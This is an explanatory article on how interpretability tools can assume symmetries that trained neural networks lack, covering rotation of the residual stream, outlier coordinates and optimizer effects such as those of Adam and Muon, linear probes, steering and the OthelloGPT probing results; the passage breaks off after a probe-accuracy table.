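# When interpretability tools assume symmetries that the model does not have

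## What does it mean for an analysis tool to assume a symmetry?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. A large network contains billions of numbers, so interpretability tools summarise it and leave details out. One tool keeps the direction of a vector and drops its length. Another gives each word of a text a single score, regardless of the other words. Leaving a detail out is safe if the network's output does not depend on it. If it does, the tool can return a clear but wrong account of what the network computes. A tool can also keep a detail that the output does not depend on, and then its result can change even though what the network does has not.

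Both mistakes are mismatches between the network's symmetries and the tool's. In mathematics, a symmetry is a change that leaves something the same. A researcher who reads the tool's result usually assumes that the two sets of symmetries agree.

### The parts of a model

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a table of learned numbers, the weights, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An activation is the vector a layer computes for one image or one token (a word or part of a word). Each unit, or neuron, produces one number in that vector.

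Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one running vector per token, called the residual stream, and each layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes a layer as two additions, first the output of an attention block and then the output of a feed-forward block. Because the blocks only add to the vector, a researcher can split a final prediction into contributions from separate components, and several tools depend on this.

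Attention moves information between tokens. An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The inner product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much the first token draws on the second. The softmax function turns these scores into positive attention weights that sum to one, and the head uses them to take a weighted sum of the values. The head therefore computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the dimension of a query vector. The feed-forward block then processes each token separately.

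Normalisation layers rescale a token's vector to a standard size before a block reads it. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. Zhang and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations and remark that interpretability studies often do the same. This makes the equations easier to read, but it removes the step that makes a block's output almost independent of the overall length of its input.

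### The tools

A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict some property of the input, such as the tense of a sentence, from the activations. In steering, a researcher adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs and looks for a change in behaviour. Both methods treat a concept as a direction in activation space, an idea for which *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) cites a large body of evidence.

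A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its units are called latents, and researchers often interpret each latent as one concept. The autoencoder is trained without labelled examples to reproduce the original activation closely while using few latents at a time.

Attribution methods measure how much one part of the input or the model contributed to an output. When the parts are input tokens, the result is a score for every word, the kind of evidence that *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes. Some methods use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes under a tiny change to the part. Others replace the part and run the model again. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model is completing a sentence about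 the capital of France, and a researcher inserts activations from a sentence about the capital of Italy to check whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. Circuit discovery repeats such measurements across the model to find a circuit, a subset of components and connections that carries out one task. The usual test of a circuit is faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behavior.

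Similarity measures compare two models, or a model and a brain. Representational similarity analysis builds a table for each system showing how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs, then compares the two tables. Centered kernel alignment makes a related comparison, and rotating one model's activations or multiplying them all by a constant doesn't change its score. Behavioural tests compare only a model's outputs, using inputs that ought to get the same answer, such as a question and its paraphrase.

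### Symmetry, invariance and equivariance

A function f is invariant under a change g to its input if f(g·x) = f(x) for every input x, where g·x is the changed input. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the absolute value |x|, which is invariant under a flip of sign. The changes that leave f's output the same make up a symmetry of f.

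Equivariance is the looser property that when the input changes, the output changes in a corresponding way. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) writes it as f(g·x) = g′·f(x), where g is the change to the input and g′ is the change to the output. For example, a heat map that shifts three pixels to the left when the image does is equivariant under shifts. If g′ leaves the output unchanged, the formula becomes f(g·x) = f(x), which is invariance.

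An analysis tool is also a function. It takes a set of activations or weights and returns a direction, a ranking or a number, and its formula determines its symmetries, whether or not anyone chose them. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) bases a test of validity on these symmetries. If a researcher reads a statistic as a property of the function that a model computes, the statistic must have the same value for every equivalent way of writing that model down.

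An engineer who wants to store weights at low precision has good reason to care how large they are, even though a different set of weights would compute the same function. But a number that depends on how the model is written describes that way of writing it, and it is a mistake to report it as a fact about what the model does. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes defining interpretability itself through symmetries. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that this proposal still needs to explain how a violated symmetry leads to a concrete failure.

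### Architecture, trained network and data

People speak of "the symmetry of a model" without saying where it holds, and a good many wrong readings start there.

A symmetry of the architecture holds for every possible setting of the weights. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, define the strictest kind as f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x), where θ stands for all the weights and the equation holds for every θ and every x. For example, swapping two hidden neurons together with all their connections changes no output. Attention also has a symmetry, because its scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product, so a change to one can cancel a change to the other. One can even rotate the coordinates of the whole residual stream, provided that every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match. Karasan finds that any rotation works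 with RMSNorm, once the gains have been moved into the neighbouring matrices, but that LayerNorm, which subtracts the average coordinate, allows only rotations that leave the direction (1, 1, …, 1) in place.

Some architectures also build in a symmetry of the input. *LieGG* (2022) gives the example of convolutional networks, whose features shift when the image shifts, whatever their weights are.

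The question here is about the trained network, which has one particular setting of the weights. For any rotation of the activations, some adjustment to the weights would preserve the output. Without that adjustment, the next layer's weights no longer match the rotated activations, and the output changes. Training may also have given some coordinates a special role, so the trained model can have preferred axes even if the architecture has none.

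Symmetries of data or meaning are facts about the world and how people write about it. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months appear together in text depends, to a good approximation, only on the interval between them. They proved that a simple word-embedding model trained on such counts will place the months on a circle. But a network that treated all months alike would fail at some tasks. Shifting every date forward by one month preserves the three-month interval between March and June, but gives the wrong answer to "which month has Christmas in it?" *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) proves more generally that relabelling inputs along a symmetry does not harm performance on tasks that respect the symmetry, but this guarantee does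 not extend to tasks that break it.

One experiment shows all of these. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to classify three-dimensional shapes, each given as a set of points. The architecture gave the model no information about the order of the points, so reordering them reordered its internal vectors in the same way. The data also had a rotational symmetry, since a chair is still a chair when rotated. The architecture did not make the network's answer invariant under rotation, so the network had to learn this from rotated copies of the shapes, and it largely did. After training with 16 rotated copies of each shape, its attention patterns hardly changed when the researchers rotated new shapes.

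The researchers also built a second set of shapes whose classes depended on properties such as the number of holes, so stretching a shape never changed its correct label. The network learned shifts, rotations and changes of size from a few transformed copies. For general linear transformations, which can stretch and shear, it needed many more copies and still ended up less accurate and less invariant. The data had the symmetry in both cases, so anyone who inferred the network's symmetries from the data would have been roughly right about rotation and wrong about shear. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) say more generally in *Measuring Learned Equivariance* that training on transformed data usually moves a network towards a symmetry but does not guarantee it.

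### Two directions of error

A tool is too invariant if it ignores a difference that the network responds to. For example, a unit might receive a number h and compute max(0, h − 1), while the tool reports only the direction of h, which for a single number is its sign. Inputs of 0.5 and 3 are both positive, so the tool describes them identically, but the unit outputs 0 for the first and 2 for the second. A reader can't recover this difference from the tool's report.

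A tool is not invariant enough if its result changes when the weights change in a way that doesn't affect what the network computes. Suppose two hidden ReLU units have activations 2 and 4, and the next layer multiplies them by outgoing weights 3 and 1, so they contribute 6 and 4 to the output. If we multiply the first unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, its activation becomes 20 and its outgoing weight 0.3, so it still contributes 6. The same cancellation happens for every input because ReLU(10z) = 10·ReLU(z), so the network's output doesn't change. But a tool that ranks units by the size of their activations puts the second unit first before the change and the first unit first after it.

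The second kind of error can sharply reduce a trained model's accuracy. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, studied a common pruning method that deletes the attention heads judged least important, scoring each head by the size of the gradient with respect to its weights. Kim multiplied some heads' query weights by a constant and divided their key weights by the same constant, which rescales the gradients without changing any prediction. In the largest of 14 pruning tests, on a model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, the rankings with and without rescaling differed on four of the 22 heads to delete. The model pruned using one ranking was 94.84% accurate, while the model pruned using the other was 50.92% accurate, which is close to chance. Kim also proved that suitable rescalings can produce any ranking of the heads, as long as the gradients are not zero.

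An ordinary pipeline can change a gradient-score ranking without anyone intending it, if one program rescales the model before another ranks. Software that compresses models routinely rescales them, sometimes just before a pruning step. The eight public models that Kim examined were close to balanced, with corrections between 0.837 and 1.077, but rankings shifted even under the mildest rescalings in the study.

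Distances between activations have the same weakness. In the experiments of *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026), changing the coordinates of a hidden layer, and adjusting the final classifier to match, left the predictions identical but changed about 28% of nearest neighbours. Tables of pairwise similarity can also mislead. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) compared such tables for small ReLU networks. The tables could be almost uncorrelated when the networks computed exactly the same function, and highly correlated when they computed different ones.

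### Why the wrong answer looks convincing

An analysis tool returns the same kind of output whether or not the model has the structure the tool assumes. A probe always yields a direction, an autoencoder always yields a list of latents, and a ranking always has a top item. None of these outputs means that the model lacks the assumed structure. People then supply an interpretation. Sharkey and colleagues describe how people find plausible meanings for arbitrarily chosen directions. They also cite a study of the language model BERT in which annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

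The usual quality scores do not help much in finding these errors. A probe that classifies whether h is positive will be right about both 0.5 and 3, but its perfect accuracy does not reflect the threshold at 1. Reconstruction error, the standard score for an autoencoder, measures how far a copy lies from the original activation. An error of 0.2 counts the same at h = 0.3, where the unit outputs zero either way, as at h = 1.5, where the error passes straight into the output. The model's own accuracy cannot reveal errors of the second kind, because by construction the change does not affect it.

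Repeating the analysis may only add false assurance. Karasan examined parallel analysis, which decides how many main directions of variation in a set of activations are more than noise. It shuffles the values within each coordinate, which destroys the relations between coordinates, and keeps only the directions with more variation than the shuffled data. Rotating the activations leaves the variation along the main directions unchanged, but it changes the spread of each coordinate and therefore the shuffled data used for comparison.

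Karasan used this procedure in a pipeline that judges whether a retrieved passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question, and ran it on five language models. None of 1,200 decisions changed with fresh random shuffles, so an ordinary replication check would have found no problem. But after a rotation that left each model's function intact, the median share of decisions that changed was 26%. Alternative scores designed to be invariant under rotation stayed the same throughout, and they separated passages with the evidence from those without it about as well as the original procedure did.

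## Do the individual coordinates of a model's activations mean anything?

A residual-stream vector in a mid-sized language model has a thousand or more coordinates, and a researcher can plot any one of them alone. If coordinate 300 is large whenever the text is about food, calling it the food coordinate makes sense only if the model's own axes are special. If any other set of perpendicular axes would work just as well, coordinate 300 is only one of infinitely many directions the researcher could have plotted.

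Many interpretability tools depend on an unstated assumption about whether the axes matter. Ranking coordinates by size, or switching them off one at a time, assumes that they do. Tools based on distances and angles give the same result after any rotation, which amounts to assuming that the choice of axes is irrelevant. Both assumptions are partly wrong for a trained language model.

### Why the residual stream should have no special axes

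Let x be the residual-stream vector for one token, and let R be a rotation, so that RᵀR is the identity. A block multiplies x by a matrix W_in, does its computation, multiplies the result by another matrix, W_out, and adds the product to x.

Now replace every W_out with R·W_out, and rotate the token embeddings (the vectors that start the stream) in the same way. The stream is a sum of these contributions, so it becomes Rx. Then replace every reading matrix W_in with W_in·Rᵀ. Each block now receives

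W_in·Rᵀ·Rx = W_in·x,

which is what it received before. The last matrix, which turns the stream into scores for the next token, cancels the rotation in the same way. The model's output is therefore the same for every input, although nearly every number in the stream has changed. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, conclude from this argument that there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to have any particular meaning.

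Without normalisation, R could be any invertible matrix. RMSNorm restricts R to matrices that preserve length. Suppose a rotation takes (3, 4) to (5, 0). Both vectors have length 5, so RMSNorm divides both by the same number. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean, which is 3.5 for (3, 4) and 2.5 for (5, 0), leaving (−0.5, 0.5) and (2.5, −2.5). These have different lengths, so no rotation takes one to the other. For this reason, LayerNorm allows only rotations that keep the direction (1, 1, …, 1) in place, as Karasan found.

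The learned gains in both kinds of layer also depend on the axes. Doubling the first coordinate and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then doubling the first coordinate. But a gain is a fixed multiplication, so one can fold it into the next matrix before rotating.

The argument that the axes are arbitrary covers only the residual stream. The axes of the feed-forward neurons are special by design, because what ReLU discards depends on the axes. For example, ReLU turns (3, −4) into (3, 0), but if we first rotate (3, −4) to (5, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged. No adjustment to the next layer's weights can compensate for the rotation for every input.

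### The outliers in a trained model

Tim Dettmers, who works on compressing models, found that certain coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. This argument does not predict that. If a model placed its features in arbitrary directions, each feature would contribute about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates, or about one thirty-sixth with 1,280 coordinates. A few very large coordinates mean that something has given the model a privileged basis, a set of axes with special statistics or a special function.

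Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of width 1,280. They counted any value above 6 or below −6 as an outlier. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates had at least one outlier over a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens each.

The threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so they also used kurtosis, the average of ((xᵢ − μ)/σ)⁴ over the coordinates of one activation, where μ is the mean of the coordinates and σ their standard deviation. The fourth power makes the measure very sensitive to a few extreme values. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) uses a version that ranges from 1, when all coordinates are equally large, to d (the number of coordinates), when one coordinate is far larger than the rest.

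If the axes are arbitrary, the expected kurtosis is 3. One can pick a random direction in a high-dimensional space by drawing every coordinate from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and rescaling the result. If every feature points in a random direction, an activation is a weighted sum of such vectors. A sum of Gaussians is Gaussian, and a Gaussian has kurtosis 3. The trained model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, but a random rotation of the same activations brought it to almost exactly 3.

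A kurtosis above 3 implies special axes, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule them out, because features with Gaussian values would also produce it.

Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes of the heavy tails. LayerNorm was the obvious candidate because it is the only step in the forward pass that depends on the axes. They replaced it with a version that subtracts no mean and has one learned scale for all coordinates. The new model performed as well as the old one, and its tails were, if anything, heavier.

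Rounding might also make individual coordinates meaningful. Computers store numbers with limited precision and lose some of it when they add large numbers to small ones, so it might help a model to keep large features in separate coordinates. To test this, the researchers took the model with the new normalisation and applied the rotation derived above to all its trained matrices. The loss was about 3.02 nats and changed far less than it does between two training runs with different random seeds. So the trained model computes the same function in any rotated coordinates, even with rounding.

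That left the possibility that rounding matters during training. The researchers trained two more models that applied fixed random rotations whenever a layer read from the stream or wrote to it. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer used the same rotation, so the layers computed in one set of coordinates while the stream carried information in another. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and write had its own rotation. Both models trained about as well as the ordinary one, and the stream in both had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

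The shared-rotation model still had outliers, though. In the coordinates its layers computed in, the tails were about as heavy as in the ordinary model. The independent-rotations model had only small tails, mainly in early layers. So outliers form along the axes in which the program stores the weights, and mostly when all layers share those axes.

The training algorithm may therefore be the cause. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, depends on the axes because it adjusts the step for each weight separately. After excluding the other candidates, Elhage and colleagues knew of no stronger dependence. They could not conclusively attribute the effect to Adam, however, since an unidentified mechanism might also be involved.

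A more direct test is to change the optimizer but keep the same model. In a replication with a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 under Adam but stayed at about 0 under stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. The experiment used such a small model because SGD needed roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The result is good evidence that Adam causes the outliers in this model, but it doesn't establish that Adam is the only cause in a model a hundred times larger.

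### How an optimizer can depend on the axes

SGD subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights. If we rotate the coordinates of the weights, the gradient and the step rotate with them. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) proves that SGD's whole path therefore rotates too, which means that SGD is equivariant under rotation.

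Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, computed coordinate by coordinate, and takes a step proportional to m/√v. Because of the squaring, Adam's steps depend on which axes the program uses. For example, take the gradient (3, 4) and the rotation that turns it into (5, 0). Squaring each coordinate after the rotation gives (25, 0), but squaring before it gives (9, 16), which the same rotation turns into (18.2, 2.4). Adam's first step follows the signs of the gradient, so it moves along (1, 1) in the original coordinates and along (1, 0) in the rotated ones, which are different directions in the space of weights.

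*Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (Xie, Mohamadi and Li, 2024) proves that reordering the coordinates does not harm Adam but that rotating them can. Its experiments and those of Maes and colleagues also show that Adam benefits from the ordinary axes. When Maes and colleagues randomly rotated the space of all the weights, training slowed by 16% for a small GPT-2 and by 96% for a vision transformer. Xie and colleagues found that Adam on a rotated problem did worse than a variant of SGD with one adaptive step size for all weights.

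This is consistent with the models of Elhage and colleagues, which trained well with rotations inside them. A rotation of all the weights mixes weights from different layers, while a rotation of the residual stream only changes what each layer reads and writes. Maes and colleagues found that rotations did more damage the more widely they mixed the weights, and that rotations that mixed only weights leading into the same neuron did no damage.

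*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) works out which optimizers depend on the choice of basis, as Adam does. Singh considers models that use two matrices U and V only through the product UVᵀ. Rotating both by a matrix Q, to UQ and VQ, leaves the product unchanged because QQᵀ is the identity. An optimizer that respects this symmetry reaches the same product from either starting point. Singh shows that an update rule that depends only on the current gradient G respects the symmetry exactly when the update has the form H(GGᵀ)·G, where the matrix H depends on G only through GGᵀ. Squaring each entry of G separately, as Adam does, doesn't fit that form.

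Four of the nine optimizers pass the symmetry test: gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and "scalar-Adam", a version of Adam with one shared scale in place of one per weight. Adam, RMSProp, signum, Lion and Adafactor fail. Singh ran all nine on recovering a simple 40 × 40 matrix from too few measurements, a problem with many perfect solutions. With each optimizer at its best step size, the worst run among those that pass had an error of 0.313, lower than the 0.337 of the best run among those that fail. The symmetry explains only part of this difference. A modified Adam that respects the rotation but still scales the rows of each matrix differently closed about 30% of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam.

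Singh then tested a real but tiny two-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 47. Singh made "twins", two copies of a network that differed only by a rotation of each attention head's query and key matrices. The rotation leaves the product of the two matrices unchanged, so the twins computed the same function. Singh trained them on the same data in the same order. Other pairs differed by a tiny random change to the weights, to show how far rounding errors alone would drive two copies apart.

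After one training step under Adam, the outputs of the rotated twins differed about 10,000 times as much as those of the disturbed pairs. By the end of training, the twins' query-key products differed by 56% of their size. Rotation alone does not change these products, so the heads had learned different attention patterns. Under SGD and scalar-Adam, the twins differed only by rounding error. Under Muon, they drifted apart later in training, but no further than the disturbed pairs did.

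Singh's rotation acts on the queries and keys inside one attention head and leaves the coordinates of the residual stream unchanged. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on optimizer design, lists the rotation symmetry of the residual stream separately from that of queries and keys. The 56% is evidence that Adam's results can depend on a choice of axes that doesn't affect the loss. It doesn't measure special axes in the residual stream or explain why Adam should produce a few huge coordinates there.

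### Does Muon remove the special axes?

Muon is an optimizer for weight matrices that several laboratories now use in place of Adam. It decomposes the gradient into UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain perpendicular directions and Σ contains their strengths, and then sets all the strengths to 1. Rotating the gradient only rotates U or V, so Muon should not favor any coordinate axis.

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens under six recipes and measured excess kurtosis, which should be 0 if the axes are arbitrary.

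| Recipe | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon, for the embeddings too | 361.35 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings, plus an embedding projection | 703.23 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings, plus single-scale normalisation | 66.69 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings, plus both changes | 0.04 |

Single-scale normalisation replaces the separate gain for each coordinate with one gain for all of them. The embedding projection is an extra learned matrix that spreads the embeddings' large values over many coordinates. With both changes, the kurtosis stayed near zero even through a trillion-token run.

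Changing the optimizer for the hidden layers alone reduced excess kurtosis by only 13%, which suggests that Adam is not the only cause of outliers. Elhage and colleagues found that heavy tails remained after they removed the separate normalisation gains from a model trained with Adam. But when Park and colleagues removed them from a model trained mostly with Muon, excess kurtosis fell from 1,575 to 67. The most likely explanation is that the optimizer, the gains and the embeddings can each produce outliers, so removing one does little while the others remain. Park and colleagues think that outliers that form anywhere in the network spread through the rest of it.

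Gong and colleagues note that practitioners who use Muon normally still train the embeddings and the output layer with Adam. This is close to the recipe that scored 1,575. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, was pretrained with a variant of Muon. The choice of optimizer is not enough reason to assume that such a model's axes are arbitrary. But Park and colleagues tested only one model size, so their results can't be used to estimate how strong its special axes are.

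Evidence from other settings is thinner. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam and Muon for fine-tuning and found that activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four of eight benchmarks, slightly higher on two and about the same on the other two. Architecture also affects kurtosis. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that models with linear attention, a less compute-intensive substitute for softmax attention, have consistently lower kurtosis than standard transformers.

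### Reading a meaning into an outlier

Before anyone looked into the optimizer, the outliers had misled researchers into thinking that activations lie in a narrow cone and that later layers lose information about meaning. Researchers had compared activations using cosine similarity, a common measure that takes the cosine of the angle between two activations and ignores their lengths. By this measure, any two words in the last layer of GPT-2 are almost perfectly similar. In the last layers of several models, the similarity scores had little or no relation to human judgements of which words are alike in meaning.

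Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined four older models: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could measure each coordinate's contribution. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99% of the average similarity between random words. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate had an average value of 180, while the other 767 averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The square of 180 is 32,400, while the squares of all the other coordinates add up to only about 455, so two unrelated words have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 whatever their other coordinates are.

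Differences in similarity depended on the same few coordinates. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from XLNet's last layer, the remaining coordinates accounted for less than 3% of the variation in the original cosine similarity scores. They also set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. The coordinates that controlled cosine similarity were not the ones that affected the predictions most.

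They recommended standardising the activations, which means subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation. After that, cosine similarity agreed better with human judgements, and the later layers no longer seemed to lose meaning. This correction works well because it relies on the outliers lying along the axes. Rotating the coordinates doesn't change cosine similarity on its own, but it does change the result of standardising. If someone had rotated the model first, the same correction would have given different similarities, even though the model still computed the same function.

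The outlier coordinates also varied with a word's position in the text and with punctuation. That pattern alone is not enough to label one of them "the punctuation coordinate" and conclude that the model uses it to keep track of punctuation. Testing whether the network uses this direction at all takes an intervention, such as setting it to zero. Why the direction coincides with a single coordinate is a separate question, and the experiments with rotations and optimizers suggest that the answer has more to do with how the model was trained than with punctuation.

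Many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token or on a punctuation mark. These attention sinks do not require extreme activations. Park and colleagues still found them in their model without outliers, where the heads produced them with moderate scores. This contradicts the theory that extreme activations arise because a head must push the scores of all other tokens towards minus infinity in order to do nothing.

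Engineers already rely on being able to change a model's axes. To save memory, they round a model's numbers to four bits, but outliers make this rounding inaccurate because they stretch the scale that all the values share. In one comparison by Park and colleagues, an Adam-trained model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of about 14,476 after simple rounding. With QuaRot, which rotates the model to spread out the outliers before rounding, the perplexity was 16.6. The rotated model computes nearly the same function as the original, but a list of what the original's coordinates mean would be useless for it.

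### What rotation-blind tools leave out

Researchers have begun to describe a functional role for the privileged basis, which is a reason to keep studying the coordinates, even though the evidence above could suggest studying only directions, distances and angles. As late as August 2026, *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) observed that researchers had described this basis only as a set of unusual axes and had not given it a functional role.

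de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, asked whether the axes of 12 language models line up with anything outside the model. They compared each model with a target, which could be another language model, brain scans of people reading the same sentences, or a linguistic property such as whether a sentence is grammatical. For every unit of the target, they found the single coordinate that correlated with it best on one part of the data, and then measured the correlation on the rest. They repeated this after random rotations of the model's activations. If the axes were arbitrary, rotation would make no difference.

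Randomly rotating the axes made a small but very consistent difference. Between pairs of language models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after the rotation, and the correlation fell for all 12 pairs. With the brain scans, the average fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another, again with a drop for all 12 models. The original axes also did better on average for word endings, grammar, word categories and ratings of how words feel or taste, although not for every model on every task.

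This alignment is largely a product of training. In small Pythia models, the advantage of the original axes was close to zero at random initialisation and grew to about 0.014 by the end of training. De Varda and colleagues suggest one way Adam could cause this. Feed-forward neurons have special axes by design, and networks trained separately tend to develop similar neurons. If Adam encourages a few neurons to write to the same coordinate of the residual stream, that coordinate could take on their pattern of responses. This is a guess, because the study didn't vary the optimizer. If it is right, an axis can be a by-product of Adam and still carry information about language.

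A tool that gives the same result after any rotation cannot detect this alignment. That includes the standard measures for comparing two models, or a model with a brain. How much this matters depends on the research question. One can rotate a finished model without changing its function, so the alignment is a property of the weights that training tends to produce. A researcher who wants to know whether separate training runs arrive at the same individual units needs a tool whose results depend on the axes.

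The same caution applies to another result from de Varda and colleagues, who trained linear probes to predict linguistic properties from the activations. The probes relied on fewer coordinates in the original axes than after a rotation. This makes the information easier for researchers to read out, but it doesn't establish that the model's later layers read from those few coordinates.

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) suggests that much of the arrangement is arbitrary. Oskin trained 12-layer models that differed only in their random seed and matched them by the directions from which they read out their predictions. In the earlier layers, different models' directions for the same concept were about 90 degrees apart, as unrelated directions usually are in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Oskin also inserted fixed rotations partway through the network, and 25 runs with 13 different rotations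 reached the same quality.

These findings are compatible with the weak preference for the original axes that de Varda and colleagues found. Their comparison let any coordinate of one model match any coordinate of another, so two models can have similar individual units in different places. When they searched for the best rotation of each model, the rotated axes matched other models and linguistic properties far better than the original axes did. A single rotation, fitted to 16 linguistic tasks at once, did about as well as a separate rotation for each task, so most of what the model represents about these properties lies along directions that combine many coordinates.

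## Are concepts stored as straight directions?

Concepts rarely line up with a single coordinate, so researchers usually study them with linear probes and steering, which work equally well in rotated coordinates. But both methods need the concept to lie along a straight line that points the same way at every activation.

### What probes and steering vectors assume

A linear probe computes w·x + b, where x is an activation, w is a vector of learned weights and b is a constant. If a vector v is at right angles to w, then w·v = 0, so

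w·(x + v) + b = w·x + b.

The probe's output is therefore invariant to any movement at right angles to w, which in a 4,096-dimensional space covers 4,095 independent directions. For example, a probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 outputs 2 for both (2, 0) and (2, 50). But a unit in the next layer that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) outputs 2 for the first and 0 for the second, so the probe is too invariant to describe what that unit receives.

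Steering replaces the activation x with x + αv, where α sets the strength. The vector v is usually a difference of means, which is the average activation over examples that show a behaviour minus the average over examples that don't. A researcher who uses the same v on every prompt assumes that it has the same effect from any starting point. If F is the rest of the model, this means that F(x + v) − F(x) doesn't depend on x. For that to hold for every x and v, F would have to be linear apart from a constant, and no useful language model is. In practice, steering relies on the weaker assumption that the effect is similar enough across the activations that actually occur, at moderate values of α.

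### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from 2025.

The strong form of the hypothesis covers all the features a network uses, while the weak form covers only some. One good counterexample refutes the strong form, but nothing refutes the weak form, because its defender can always reply that the feature wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore argue that such a claim means little unless it specifies a model, a layer, a feature and a set of inputs. They also separate two claims that people often confuse: that a linear probe can read a feature from the activations, and that the model uses that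 direction to produce its output.

The weak form has a lot of support. Researchers have found directions for the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, the release dates of books, and political perspective. Anthropic's researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model wrote about the bridge when they increased the activation along it. An older source of the idea is word embeddings, where the vector from "man" to "woman" is close to the vector from "king" to "queen".

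Early results with word embeddings depended on the test, however. The GloVe embeddings answered 75% of the questions in one set of analogies and under 30% in a larger set. More recently, Merullo and colleagues found that, in the models they tested, a linear map takes countries to their capitals but doesn't take companies to their chief executives. The linear relations tended to be those whose paired terms often appear together in the training data.

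The proofs that training favours straight directions apply to the last layer, where the model takes the inner product of the activation with each token's output vector. But most experiments find that probes and steering work best in the middle layers, and nobody has a good explanation for this.

### A probe that failed because of its labels

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board, and a move flips any row of the opponent's discs that it traps between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called OthelloGPT to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, with no description of the board in the training data. They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations. Linear probes did poorly, but nonlinear probes with one hidden layer did very well.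 This seemed to show that the model represents the board nonlinearly in its activations.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same model but changed the labels to mark whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy across layers |
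|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2–75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 63.4–98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9–99.6% |

Always guessing the most likely state for each square scored 61.8%, so the linear probes for colour had learned rather little.

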